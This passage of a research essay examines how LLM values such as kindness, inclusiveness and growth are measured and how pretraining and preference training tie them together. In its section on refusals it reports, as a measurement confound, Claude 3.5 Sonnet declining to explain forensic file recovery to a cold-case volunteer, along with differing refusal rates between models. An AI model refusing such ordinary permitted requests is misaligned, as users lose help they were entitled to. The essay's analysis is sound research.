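A questionnaire given before and after tuning could therefore show kindness and inclusiveness rising together even if tuning mainly changed how the model answers recognisable questions. In the same four pairs, questionnaire scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while probability-based scores rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the probabilities in similar ways across the pairs, but it affected different values from those that changed on the questionnaire.

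Correlations across personas have the same weakness. When Song and colleagues gave models a gender, age group, political leaning or level of education, the models' answers to the 40-item questionnaire shifted much as real people in those groups differ. The average cosine similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For shifts in the probabilities, it was −0.03. The human-like circle of values that Rozen and colleagues found also came from questionnaire answers, so models may not reproduce it in ordinary conversation.

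Recognition of what the items measure is a less likely explanation for the strong correlations across the 27 models in the Value Portrait table, because models can hardly tell what those items measure. But the models were rating how well each answer matched their own thoughts, and such ratings may not reflect what they would write.

### Refusals

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by scoring free-form answers, but then a single refusal can affect the scores for many values. Anthropic published a large test of this kind in 2025, with 43,960 questions that each involve a trade-off between two values. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. Its refusal led to scores of 2 out of 6 for "legal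 justice" and 0 for "experience sharing".

The researchers treated every question as a contest between two values and used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the values for each model. They then tested how well the rankings predicted the results of contests they had left out. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The rankings reached 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated.

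*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) suggests that much of the correlation between values may come from refusals. For each of 265 values, the researchers calculated how often the answers that express it most strongly are refusals. For example, a model can strongly express "intellectual property rights" by declining to copy something. They correlated these refusal scores with the value scores of 12 frontier models. Many of the correlations were strong, with positive ones for the Claude models and negative ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

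Two models that differed only in how readily they refuse would still appear to have very different value rankings, and all the values a model can express by refusing would rise and fall together. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) attributes most of the value change in one open model during DPO to fewer refusals.

Refusals could also make growth and kindness look like opposing values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes "trauma responsiveness" as a safe value and "goal orientation" as a non-safe one. A model that refused more often could then appear to protect vulnerable people more and support their goals less, even if its advice to ordinary users stayed the same.

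To remove the problem, the researchers built a second test from questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with example answers that contained no refusals. The new value scores still correlated with the old refusal scores. When they tracked how values changed in training, the correlation was weaker than on the original test but did not disappear. These results are some evidence that a real common factor remains without refusals. The researchers suspect that a broader "safety" factor connects these values, with refusal as one of its effects. But they filtered the questions using only that model's refusals, so other models may still have refused some of them.

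Refusals matter especially for benevolence and universalism, the equivalents of kindness and inclusiveness. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models to express a value to a chosen degree, from strongly in favour to strongly against. Models refused most often when the prompt asked for strong opposition, and their refusal rates differed most for these two values. Prompts did little to turn either Claude 4 or Microsoft's Phi-4 against them, but Claude 4 refused much more often. A test that gives both models the same benevolence score would miss this difference in behaviour.

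### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character, the ratings were too highly and too evenly correlated to be believable. He concluded that each officer's general opinion of a man had influenced all the ratings, an error now known as the halo effect.

A model that scores other models' answers can make the same error. Suppose that kindness and inclusiveness each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ, and that a judge adds its overall liking for an answer, with variance h, to both scores. If liking is unrelated to the two traits, the observed correlation is

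$$r_{\text{one judge}} = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h}$$

If the traits are unrelated and h is 0.5, they will appear to correlate at 0.33. If the true correlation is 0.5, it will appear to be 0.67. Now suppose that one judge scores kindness and another scores inclusiveness, and that their likings are independent. The correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{two judges}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + h}$$

With separate judges, unrelated traits correctly show a correlation of zero, but a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.33. Using separate judges therefore removes the inflation that a single judge causes, but it understates real correlations.

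Scoring more answers doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias towards one model's style. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to long, well-organised answers might rate a model that writes them as kinder, more inclusive and more growth-oriented in every conversation.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested model judges on summaries of news articles and found that when a judge rated several qualities together, its earlier ratings influenced the later ones. Rating summaries is a different task from rating values, but the same could easily happen when a judge scores kindness, inclusiveness and growth in one reply. Asking about one trait per prompt would prevent this, but the judge's general liking for an answer could still affect each score.

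Psychologists have long disputed whether a similar error explains correlations between people's personality traits. Okada and colleagues based their invented people on correlations from a 2010 meta-analysis by van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker. If we reverse neuroticism so that high scores mean emotional stability, all ten correlations between the Big Five are positive, ranging from 0.17 to 0.43. The first principal component captures about 45% of the variance, compared with 20% for unrelated traits, and all five weights have the same sign, which is the pattern a general factor of personality would produce.

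Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the factor is real, partly because people who score high on it get better performance ratings from their supervisors. But supervisors' ratings can also show a halo effect. Anusic and colleagues (2009) compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by others who knew them. If some people really were better on all five traits, different raters should agree on who they were. They found that the general factor was mostly specific to each rater, while two narrower factors showed moderate agreement. They concluded that the general factor in self-ratings mainly reflects how positively people see themselves.

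Rushton and colleagues (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. They studied Italian high-school students who rated themselves and were rated by their parents and teachers, and they report a general factor that remained after they separated out the effect of who did the rating. Agreement between raters is good evidence of a real factor, but parents and teachers may also agree about a student because they talk to each other. Model judges could similarly agree because they come from the same developer or learned from the same preference data.

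### Centring

Scoring can also hide a general factor, because centred scores always add up to zero. To see how much this matters, suppose that there are k values, each with variance σ² across models, and that r̄ is the average correlation between them. If the scores always add up to the same total, the total has no variance:

$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar{r}\,\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

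The average correlation must be −0.5 for three values, −0.11 for ten and about −0.004 for 265. A researcher who measures only three values could easily mistake this negative correlation for a real conflict between them.

A longer list makes the forced negative correlation negligible, but centring still removes any uniform rise. If a model scores 3 for kindness, 4 for inclusiveness and 5 for growth orientation, and training raises these to 4, 5 and 6, the centred scores are −1, 0 and 1 both before and after training, so the improvement disappears. Centring also removes correlation that all the values share across models. If all k values have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, every pair will correlate at −1/(k−1) after centring, whether the original correlation was 0 or 0.9.

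Rankings based on contests between values also show only relative priorities, even without centring, because a contest only shows which value won. The rankings of 265 values can therefore show that Claude puts ethics further ahead of efficiency than another model does, but not that Claude holds both values more strongly. Likewise, the strong correlation between benevolence and universalism in the Value Portrait table shows only that they rise together relative to the other eight values.

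Psychologists centre scores because some people choose high numbers for almost everything. But centring can't distinguish that habit from really caring more about every value. Researchers who want to know whether models have a general factor should report both centred and uncentred scores and find another way to deal with response habits.

### Comparing several methods

Salecha and colleagues recommend the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Researchers measure several traits using several methods, then compare correlations within each method to correlations between methods.

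Suppose that we measure kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation in many models, once with a questionnaire (Q) and once by having a judge score conversations (J). In truth, kindness and inclusiveness correlate at 0.6, and growth is unrelated to either. Each method adds its own bias, which raises or lowers all three scores together and varies as much across models as the traits do. The correlations would then be:

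| | Kindness (Q) | Inclusiveness (Q) | Growth (Q) | Kindness (J) | Inclusiveness (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness (Q) | 0.8 | | | | |
| Growth (Q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Kindness (J) | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0 | | |
| Inclusiveness (J) | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Growth (J) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kindness, inclusiveness and growth all correlate when measured by the questionnaire alone or by the judge alone, but only kindness and inclusiveness correlate across the two methods, at 0.3. Growth on the questionnaire is unrelated to either of the other traits in conversations, so using just one method would wrongly suggest that all three rise together. Because both methods are imperfect, even the same trait correlates at only 0.5 between them (in bold). Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 corrects for this and gives an estimate of 0.6 for the true correlation between kindness and inclusiveness.

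Campbell and Fiske wanted different measures of the same trait to correlate, and to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when the latter use the same method. The example fails the last requirement because kindness on the questionnaire correlates more strongly with inclusiveness on the questionnaire (0.8) than with kindness in conversations (0.5). So neither method is good enough on its own to separate the two traits.

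This works only if the two methods have unrelated biases. If the judge and the tested models learned similar standards for what sounds good, a model that rates itself too highly on a questionnaire may also write answers that the judge overrates. This shared bias would then raise the correlations between methods too, and growth and kindness would appear related even if they were not.

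## How could web text and preference training tie values together?

If kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation still correlate after corrections for measurement, the cause may be the text the base model learned from. People who describe someone as kind often describe the same person as fair and generous, and a model can't predict text well without learning which descriptions tend to appear together.

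### Trait words in ordinary writing

To find out which traits go together, psychologists traditionally asked people to rate themselves or others on hundreds of adjectives, then correlated the ratings. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) instead took the similarities between adjectives from language models, which drew on millions of times more text than a survey collects. The resulting structure was very similar to the one in people's ratings, and it changed little with a different set of adjectives, a different query or a different language model. The paper came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT, so preference training is unlikely to have produced the structure.

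*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) tested whether a single dimension runs through all the trait words in three sets from well-known earlier studies. It found a general factor that ran from socially undesirable traits to desirable ones. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in ratings that Saucier and Goldberg published in 1997.

Other researchers find several dimensions in the same kind of material. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to the probabilities that a model gives to trait adjectives. The top five dimensions corresponded to the Big Five and together explained 74.3% of the variance. There could still be a general factor, because five distinct traits can all correlate positively with one another. The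 74.3% is a combined figure, so it doesn't show whether one dimension is much larger than the other four.

Growth orientation may be less closely tied to the other traits than they are to each other. Openness, which includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, is probably the Big Five trait closest to growth, and Cutler and Condon recovered it only weakly and inconsistently.

All three studies concern how people describe one another, not how they write. A gossip columnist can call an actress warm and open-minded in an article that is itself cruel and narrow-minded. Descriptions matter to a chat assistant mainly because the assistant is a kind of character. Once a prompt or training establishes that the character is kind, the model will tend to give it the other traits people usually attribute to kind characters. The model learns these associations even if they come from a halo effect in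 the people who wrote the text.

To predict the effect of preference training, we instead need to know how the traits vary together among the answers a model might give to one prompt.

### How rewarding one trait moves another

Write π for the trained model's probabilities over answers and π_ref for those of the reference model, usually the SFT model. In RLHF, the developer's aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

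The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, use this equation to express R in terms of π*, and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Training can't affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical.

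The trained model therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.5.

Now suppose that we can score every answer on several traits and that t is the list of scores. Among the reference model's answers to a prompt, the scores are normally distributed with averages μ and covariance matrix S, a table of how much each trait varies and how each pair varies together. The reward is a weighted sum of the traits, w·t. Multiplying the normal density by the reward factor gives

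$$p^*(t) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(t-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(t-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,w^\top t\right)$$

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution. Its covariance matrix is still S, and its averages are

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{1}{\beta}\,S\,w$$

For example, let every trait have a variance of 1, and let kindness correlate at 0.6 with inclusiveness and at 0.1 with growth, while inclusiveness and growth correlate at 0.3. With β = 1, the averages move as follows:

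| What the developer rewards | Kindness | Inclusiveness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness only | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Inclusiveness only | +0.60 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| Kindness, with a penalty of 0.6 on inclusiveness | +0.64 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| All three equally | +1.70 | +1.90 | +1.40 |

When the developer rewards only kindness, inclusiveness rises by 0.6 for each unit gained in kindness. This happens even though the reward model correctly measured the kindness the judges wanted. The reference model's kinder answers also tended to be more inclusive, so making them more likely raised both traits. A developer who wanted to leave inclusiveness unchanged would have to penalise it, which in this example would reduce the gain in kindness by more than a third.

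If we measure the traits in standard deviations, the formula gives the same ratio in both directions. Rewarding kindness raises inclusiveness by 0.6 units for each unit that kindness rises, and rewarding inclusiveness raises kindness at the same rate. If a training experiment found a large difference between the two directions, that would count against this explanation, or at least against its assumptions.

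Training shifts the averages but leaves the correlation across answers at 0.6. The correlation across models, however, can become much stronger. Suppose three developers start from the same reference model, reward only kindness, and set β to 2, 1 and 0.5. Average kindness rises by 0.5, 1 and 2, and average inclusiveness by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, so the two averages correlate perfectly across the three models.

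The same thing happens in a milder form if developers decide independently how much to reward kindness and how much to reward inclusiveness. If the two weights vary equally, the covariance across models is proportional to S squared. For these two traits, that gives variances of 1.36 and a covariance of 1.2, or a correlation of 0.88. A moderate correlation that a base model learned from text could therefore become a strong correlation across finished models, even if no developer linked the two traits.

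### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes normally distributed scores, a linear reward and complete optimisation, but real scores have a ceiling. If nearly all the reference model's answers are already as kind as the scale allows, kindness hardly varies, and rewarding it can change the scores only slightly. In the formula, halving the standard deviation of every trait cuts each shift to a quarter.

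Judges' preferences may not be linear either. They might like some warmth but dislike too much of it, or value kindness more in an inclusive answer. Suppose kindness and inclusiveness scores are unrelated in the reference model, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward is 0.3 times their product. At β = 1, their correlation across answers after training is 0.3. Preference training can therefore create a correlation across answers, but only if the reward for one trait depends on the other.

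Complete optimisation is also unrealistic, because developers stop training early and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces during training. A rare answer that is very kind but not at all inclusive may never come up, even though the formula's result depends on such answers.

DPO has the same optimum in theory, if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges' choices and the comparisons cover all the answers the model could give. In practice, developers use a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. These pairs contain no direct information about most of the answers the model would write itself, so how training changes those answers depends on how the network generalises. The changes then depend on S and also on the traits that happened to differ between preferred and rejected answers.

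The formula predicts that halving β doubles the shift. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* combined DPO training with prompts for the same value, and its results did not follow this rule closely. Empathy appeared in 57% of answers at β = 0.9, 71% at 0.1 and 69% at 0.01. The share of answers that show a value differs from an average score, but by the formula it should not have fallen at the lowest β.

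### What a reward model credits

The discussion so far assumes that the reward matches what judges want. But a reward model has to learn their preferences from their choices, and it can reward a value that merely accompanies the one they cared about.

This error arises when the trait that matters to judges is harder to detect than a trait correlated with it. Kindness, for example, can depend on tact and timing, while inclusiveness often shows in particular words. If judges care only about kindness and the reward model can measure both traits exactly, then with enough comparisons it will learn to give inclusiveness no weight, even though the two are correlated.

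Suppose that the differences between paired answers in kindness and inclusiveness each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ. The reward model sees inclusiveness exactly but sees kindness with random error of variance v. In a linear regression that predicts what the judges wanted, the weights are

$$b_{\text{kindness}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad b_{\text{inclusiveness}} = \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2}$$

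Without error, inclusiveness gets no weight. With ρ = 0.6 and v = 1, kindness gets a weight of 0.39 and inclusiveness 0.37, even though the judges did not care about inclusiveness. The Bradley-Terry formula would give somewhat different numbers, but the problem is the same. The trained model then becomes more inclusive both because the reward model rewards inclusiveness directly and because of the covariance in S.

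Reward models may also represent several values as one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature that correlated positively with human preference was described as ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. If a reward model relies on such a feature for both respect and privacy, it can't reward one without also rewarding the other. But GPT-4o wrote the description from examples that activated the feature, and a short label can make a feature look broader or more coherent than it is.

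*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of confounding in real data. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted one answer's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its meaning) from the other's. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify 32 features that recurred in these differences, and GPT-5 to describe each feature in words. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

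In Community Alignment, a dataset that covers a wide range of values, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, one answer advised renting or buying second-hand. The judges were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on such pairs could still learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when the user asks about it. Movva and colleagues stress that the features they identified only correlate with judges' choices, but a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

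One remedy is to ask judges for their reasons. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone choosing mushrooms says they preferred one for its colour and shape. This implies that its weight may not matter, which the choice alone would not reveal. A judge of chat answers could similarly say that an answer won because it was kind, and that its inclusiveness made no difference.

### Usefulness and values in preference datasets

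If preference data tie kindness, inclusiveness and growth together, raters should tend to prefer answers with these traits. But the most detailed ratings mostly concern other qualities. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset in which people scored answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. The correlation with correctness was 0.85 in its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023).

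Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so they are almost the same score, and comparisons based on either would be hard to tell apart. Part of this correlation may be a halo effect. But judges can also score attributes separately, as they did with verbosity. The five attributes don't include kindness, inclusiveness or growth, so these correlations don't directly show whether judges link those traits.

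*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) looked at the reasons judges wrote for their choices. A language model sorted the reasons using a list of factors that included politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. Factors close to the five HelpSteer attributes came up in 90.1% of the reasons, and stylistic ones in only 5.9%. But judges may not know everything that influenced them, and a warm tone could make an answer seem more helpful without anyone mentioning it.

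Movva and colleagues didn't rely on stated reasons. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so values had more room to matter than in ordinary use. These are some of their results for Community Alignment:

| Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Practical suggestions, without ethical or philosophical reframing | +36 |
| Actionable steps instead of abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
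| Gradual preparation, with prerequisites first | +13 |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Priority on education and learning | −6 |
| Emphasis on growth, resilience and community support | −7 |

The last feature combines growth with supporting other people. The researchers didn't specify this combination in advance, so the two themes apparently tended to occur together in the answers. Answers that emphasised them lost slightly more often than they won, so by the formula for the shift, training on these comparisons could make growth and community support fall together.

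Judges may have disliked talk about growth more than they disliked help with it. They favoured gradual preparation, and one praised a drawing lesson that began with basic shapes because it would help a beginner. A model trained on such choices could become better at helping people learn while mentioning growth less often. A test based on words like "resilience" would then show a fall in growth orientation.

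How the developer generates the answers also limits what judges can reward. If both answers in every pair are equally kind, a reward model can't learn anything about kindness from the judges' choices. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, so they differ more in topic than in tone. In PRISM, 21 models answered independently, and their answers differ more often in tone or in whether they engage with the question.

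Other datasets show the opposite preference on emotional support. Answers that offered generic emotional support instead of advice had a 7-point advantage in PRISM, and those with anecdotes and encouragement instead of concrete guidance had a 10-point advantage on Reddit. The rewards could therefore partly cancel out if a developer mixes datasets.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) also analysed PRISM, in which people rated answers on a 100-point slider. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and several other traits. Reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one variable. This is a small example of two qualities whose effects researchers can't separate with the data they have.

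In a regression that included all the traits, the coefficient for the logarithm of the score was 1.22 for reasoning and nuance, 0.18 for compassion and −0.16 for curiosity. Compassion therefore helped much less than good reasoning. Curiosity, which here means trying to understand someone by asking questions, lowered scores on average but raised an answer's odds of getting the top score. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that reducing feedback to a choice between answers may lose important details and could even reverse the apparent direction of a trait's effect.

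### Which answer shows the value?

Two counts of the values in preference datasets seem to contradict each other. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's public preference dataset by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest and two other datasets. The most common values were information seeking and wisdom/knowledge, while well-being, justice and rights were among the rarest. But *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* lists empathy among the most common values in four datasets, including the same Anthropic one.

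The difference probably comes from how the researchers labelled the texts. Obi and colleagues gave each text a single label, so a gentle explanation of how to fill in a tax form would count as information and not as empathy. Such labels can't show whether values occur together. The other researchers had a model list every value it found. Obi and colleagues also included rejected answers from Anthropic's dataset, so their figures show how common a value is, not whether judges rewarded it.

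*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* comes closer to measuring reward. For pairs in which only one answer showed a given value, the researchers counted how often judges had preferred that answer. Some of the counts are:

| Value | In the preferred answer only | In the rejected answer only | Share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 46.8% |
| Curiosity | 7,306 | 8,452 | 46.4% |
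| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | 45.4% |
| Fairness | 6,286 | 6,132 | 50.6% |
| Open-mindedness | 2,977 | 2,849 | 51.1% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 38.5% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 36.1% |

Judges rejected the empathetic answer slightly more often than they chose it, which suggests they don't generally reward kindness. With more than 66,000 pairs, the gap is far too large to be chance. Fairness and open-mindedness, which are close to inclusiveness, made almost no difference. Judges did tend to reject deceptive and violent answers, so the counts can show a strong preference. Mehar Bhatia and colleagues, who followed models' values through successive stages of tuning, likewise found only a small gap in values between preferred and rejected answers in common datasets.

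The empathy labels are unreliable, though. Human annotators checked 100 examples for each value and confirmed only 38% of those for empathy and 54% for curiosity, compared with 84% for honesty. The researchers think people take empathy for granted in a chat assistant and note it only when an answer shows more than usual. If so, many of the unconfirmed labels refer to routine politeness and are not exactly wrong.

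These errors could hide a preference in either direction. Let p be the share of correctly labelled empathetic answers that judges preferred, and q the share of wrongly labelled ones. Then

$$0.38\,p + 0.62\,q = 0.468$$

If the wrong labels are unrelated to judges' choices, q is 50% and p is about 42%, so judges disliked real empathy more than the raw count suggests. But if many of the wrong labels belong to apologetic refusals that judges rejected, q might be 40% and p would be about 58%. We can't tell whether judges favour empathy without knowing which responses were mislabelled.

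Raw counts also don't adjust for other features of the answers. Empathetic answers might be longer, vaguer or more likely to be refusals, and lose for those reasons. Compassion had a small positive effect in PRISM after Kyrychenko and colleagues adjusted for other traits, so judges may mildly like empathy but dislike features that often come with it. A reward model that failed to separate empathy from those features would make the trained model less empathetic.

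On this evidence, judges don't reward kindness, inclusiveness and growth strongly or consistently enough for those rewards alone to explain why all three would rise together. Judges do consistently reward direct and useful answers, which could still raise the three traits if the reference model's most useful answers also tend to be kind, inclusive and encouraging. For instance, if usefulness correlates at 0.3 with kindness, raising usefulness by two standard deviations would raise kindness by 0.6 standard deviations. The counts for single values can't confirm this explanation because they don't show how each value varies with usefulness among the model's own answers.

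### Values that developers ask for together

Developers may also want all of these traits and train for them. Companies publish constitutions and model specifications that describe how their models should behave, and they include several values in each. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* cites Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec among its sources for values that people expect of models, such as honesty, optimism and curiosity. It also notes that constitutions mention empathy several times.

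Developers can use such a document to write or select example answers for SFT, to instruct human judges, or to give an AI judge principles for comparing answers. Ordinary preference datasets may then be a poor guide to what a company rewards. For example, a company can collect comparisons in which the more empathetic answer wins, even if judges elsewhere are indifferent to empathy.

Developers' deliberate choices can make values correlate across models even when training one value doesn't change the others. Suppose the three traits are unrelated in the reference model's answers, and each of three developers rewards all three traits equally, the first with a weight of 0.5, the second with 1 and the third with 2. At β = 1, every trait rises by 0.5 in the first model, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, so the traits correlate perfectly across the three models.

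A specification could also tie values together within individual answers. Suppose it requires the model to show care by helping users develop their own skills. A judge applying this rule will prefer answers that show both kindness and support for growth to answers that show only one. The reward then depends on the combination, so training can make the two traits correlate across answers even if they were unrelated in the web text.

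Developers can also train models to have combinations of traits other than the usual kindness, inclusiveness and encouragement. Researchers have used character training to give models sarcastic and nonchalant personas as well as loving ones, by having a model learn from a larger model's answers and then from its own. The usual combination may be popular partly because companies think customers want it.

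## At which stage of training are a model's values set?

Web text, preference data and a developer's deliberate choices enter training at different times, so knowing when a model's values change can help tell these causes apart. Some researchers give different base models the same later training and check whether the resulting models still differ. Others measure one model's values after every stage. Most of them study qualities related to kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation, such as politeness or political opinions.

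### Different base models, same preference data

A reward model may keep some leanings of the language model it is built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for them in ten leading reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each of a long list of one-word answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to detect two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency is about individual goals ("freedom", "success", "skills"), and communion is about relationships ("love", "friends", "family"). Communion is close to kindness. Agency overlaps with growth orientation, especially growth as achievement, but it also covers independence.

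On 27 questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing, so each model's familiarity with the words can't be the only cause. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still favored communion words over agency words. Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

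The rankings included only agency and communion words, so one group could rise only if the other fell. The study can therefore show that the choice of base model affects which concern comes first, but not that kindness and growth conflict. A second dictionary, of moral words, is more relevant to this question. On the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did, and words about fairness lower, though the difference in fairness was not significant on the negative questions. If care stands for kindness and fairness for part of inclusiveness, changing the base model can raise one relative to the other.

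To find the origin of these leanings, Christian and colleagues compared how likely the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. The same pattern appeared in both the tuned and untuned versions.

They also used the mathematics of RLHF to compare whole vocabularies. Rearranging the formula for the best possible trained model gives the reward of an answer as β times ln(π\*/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. We can therefore treat the difference between any two models' log probabilities as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw difference exaggerates words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability of the word. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the score is

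$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word with q = 0.4 and p = 0.1 scores 0.35, while a word with q at one in a million and p at one in a billion scores only 0.0000035, despite a much larger log difference of 6.9. To check the score, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the score identified all ten. When they compared tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

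### How long the difference lasts

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data can overwrite these leanings by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then persisted. The shared data brought the models closer together as communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model and agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based one.

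The researchers then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The amount of data mattered much more than its source, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the gap between Llama and Gemma. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

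All the reward models in the training experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so the initial gap may partly reflect Google's and Meta's tuning. Only the comparison of untuned versions suggests that the gap comes from pretraining. The two untuned models also differ in size and vocabulary as well as in training text, so we can't attribute the gap to the text alone.

These leanings can affect a finished chat model twice, because a developer may build both the reward model and the model being trained from the same base model. Suppose a Gemma-based reference model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a Gemma-based reward model gives "love" half a point more than the judges' choices justify. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7, so "love" becomes about 5.4 times as likely as "freedom". The penalty for moving far from the reference model can't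 correct this, because it preserves the reference model's bias and does nothing about the reward model's.

A shared base model is therefore another possible cause of correlations between values across models. If several companies build on Llama and several on Gemma, any values that differ between the two families will correlate with each other across the companies' models, even if every company used the same preference data.

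### Kindness against honesty

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, measured something closer to everyday kindness. Suppose a friend asks how their cake tasted, and you would give it one star out of five. "Terrible" is informative, "amazing" is kind, and "not amazing" is a bit of both. The researchers gave models situations like this with eight possible replies, then fitted an existing model of human politeness to the choices. If s is the speaker's true opinion, the probability of reply u is

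$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\left[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\right]\right)$$

U_inf is high if a listener could work out the true opinion from the reply. U_soc is high if the listener would think the cake was good. U_pre is high if the speaker would appear to balance honesty and kindness as intended. The three weights ω add up to 1, and α measures how closely the choices follow them.

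Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on one of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen generally ended up putting more weight on being informative, and slightly less on the listener's feelings, than Llama did. They conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference dataset or the algorithm.

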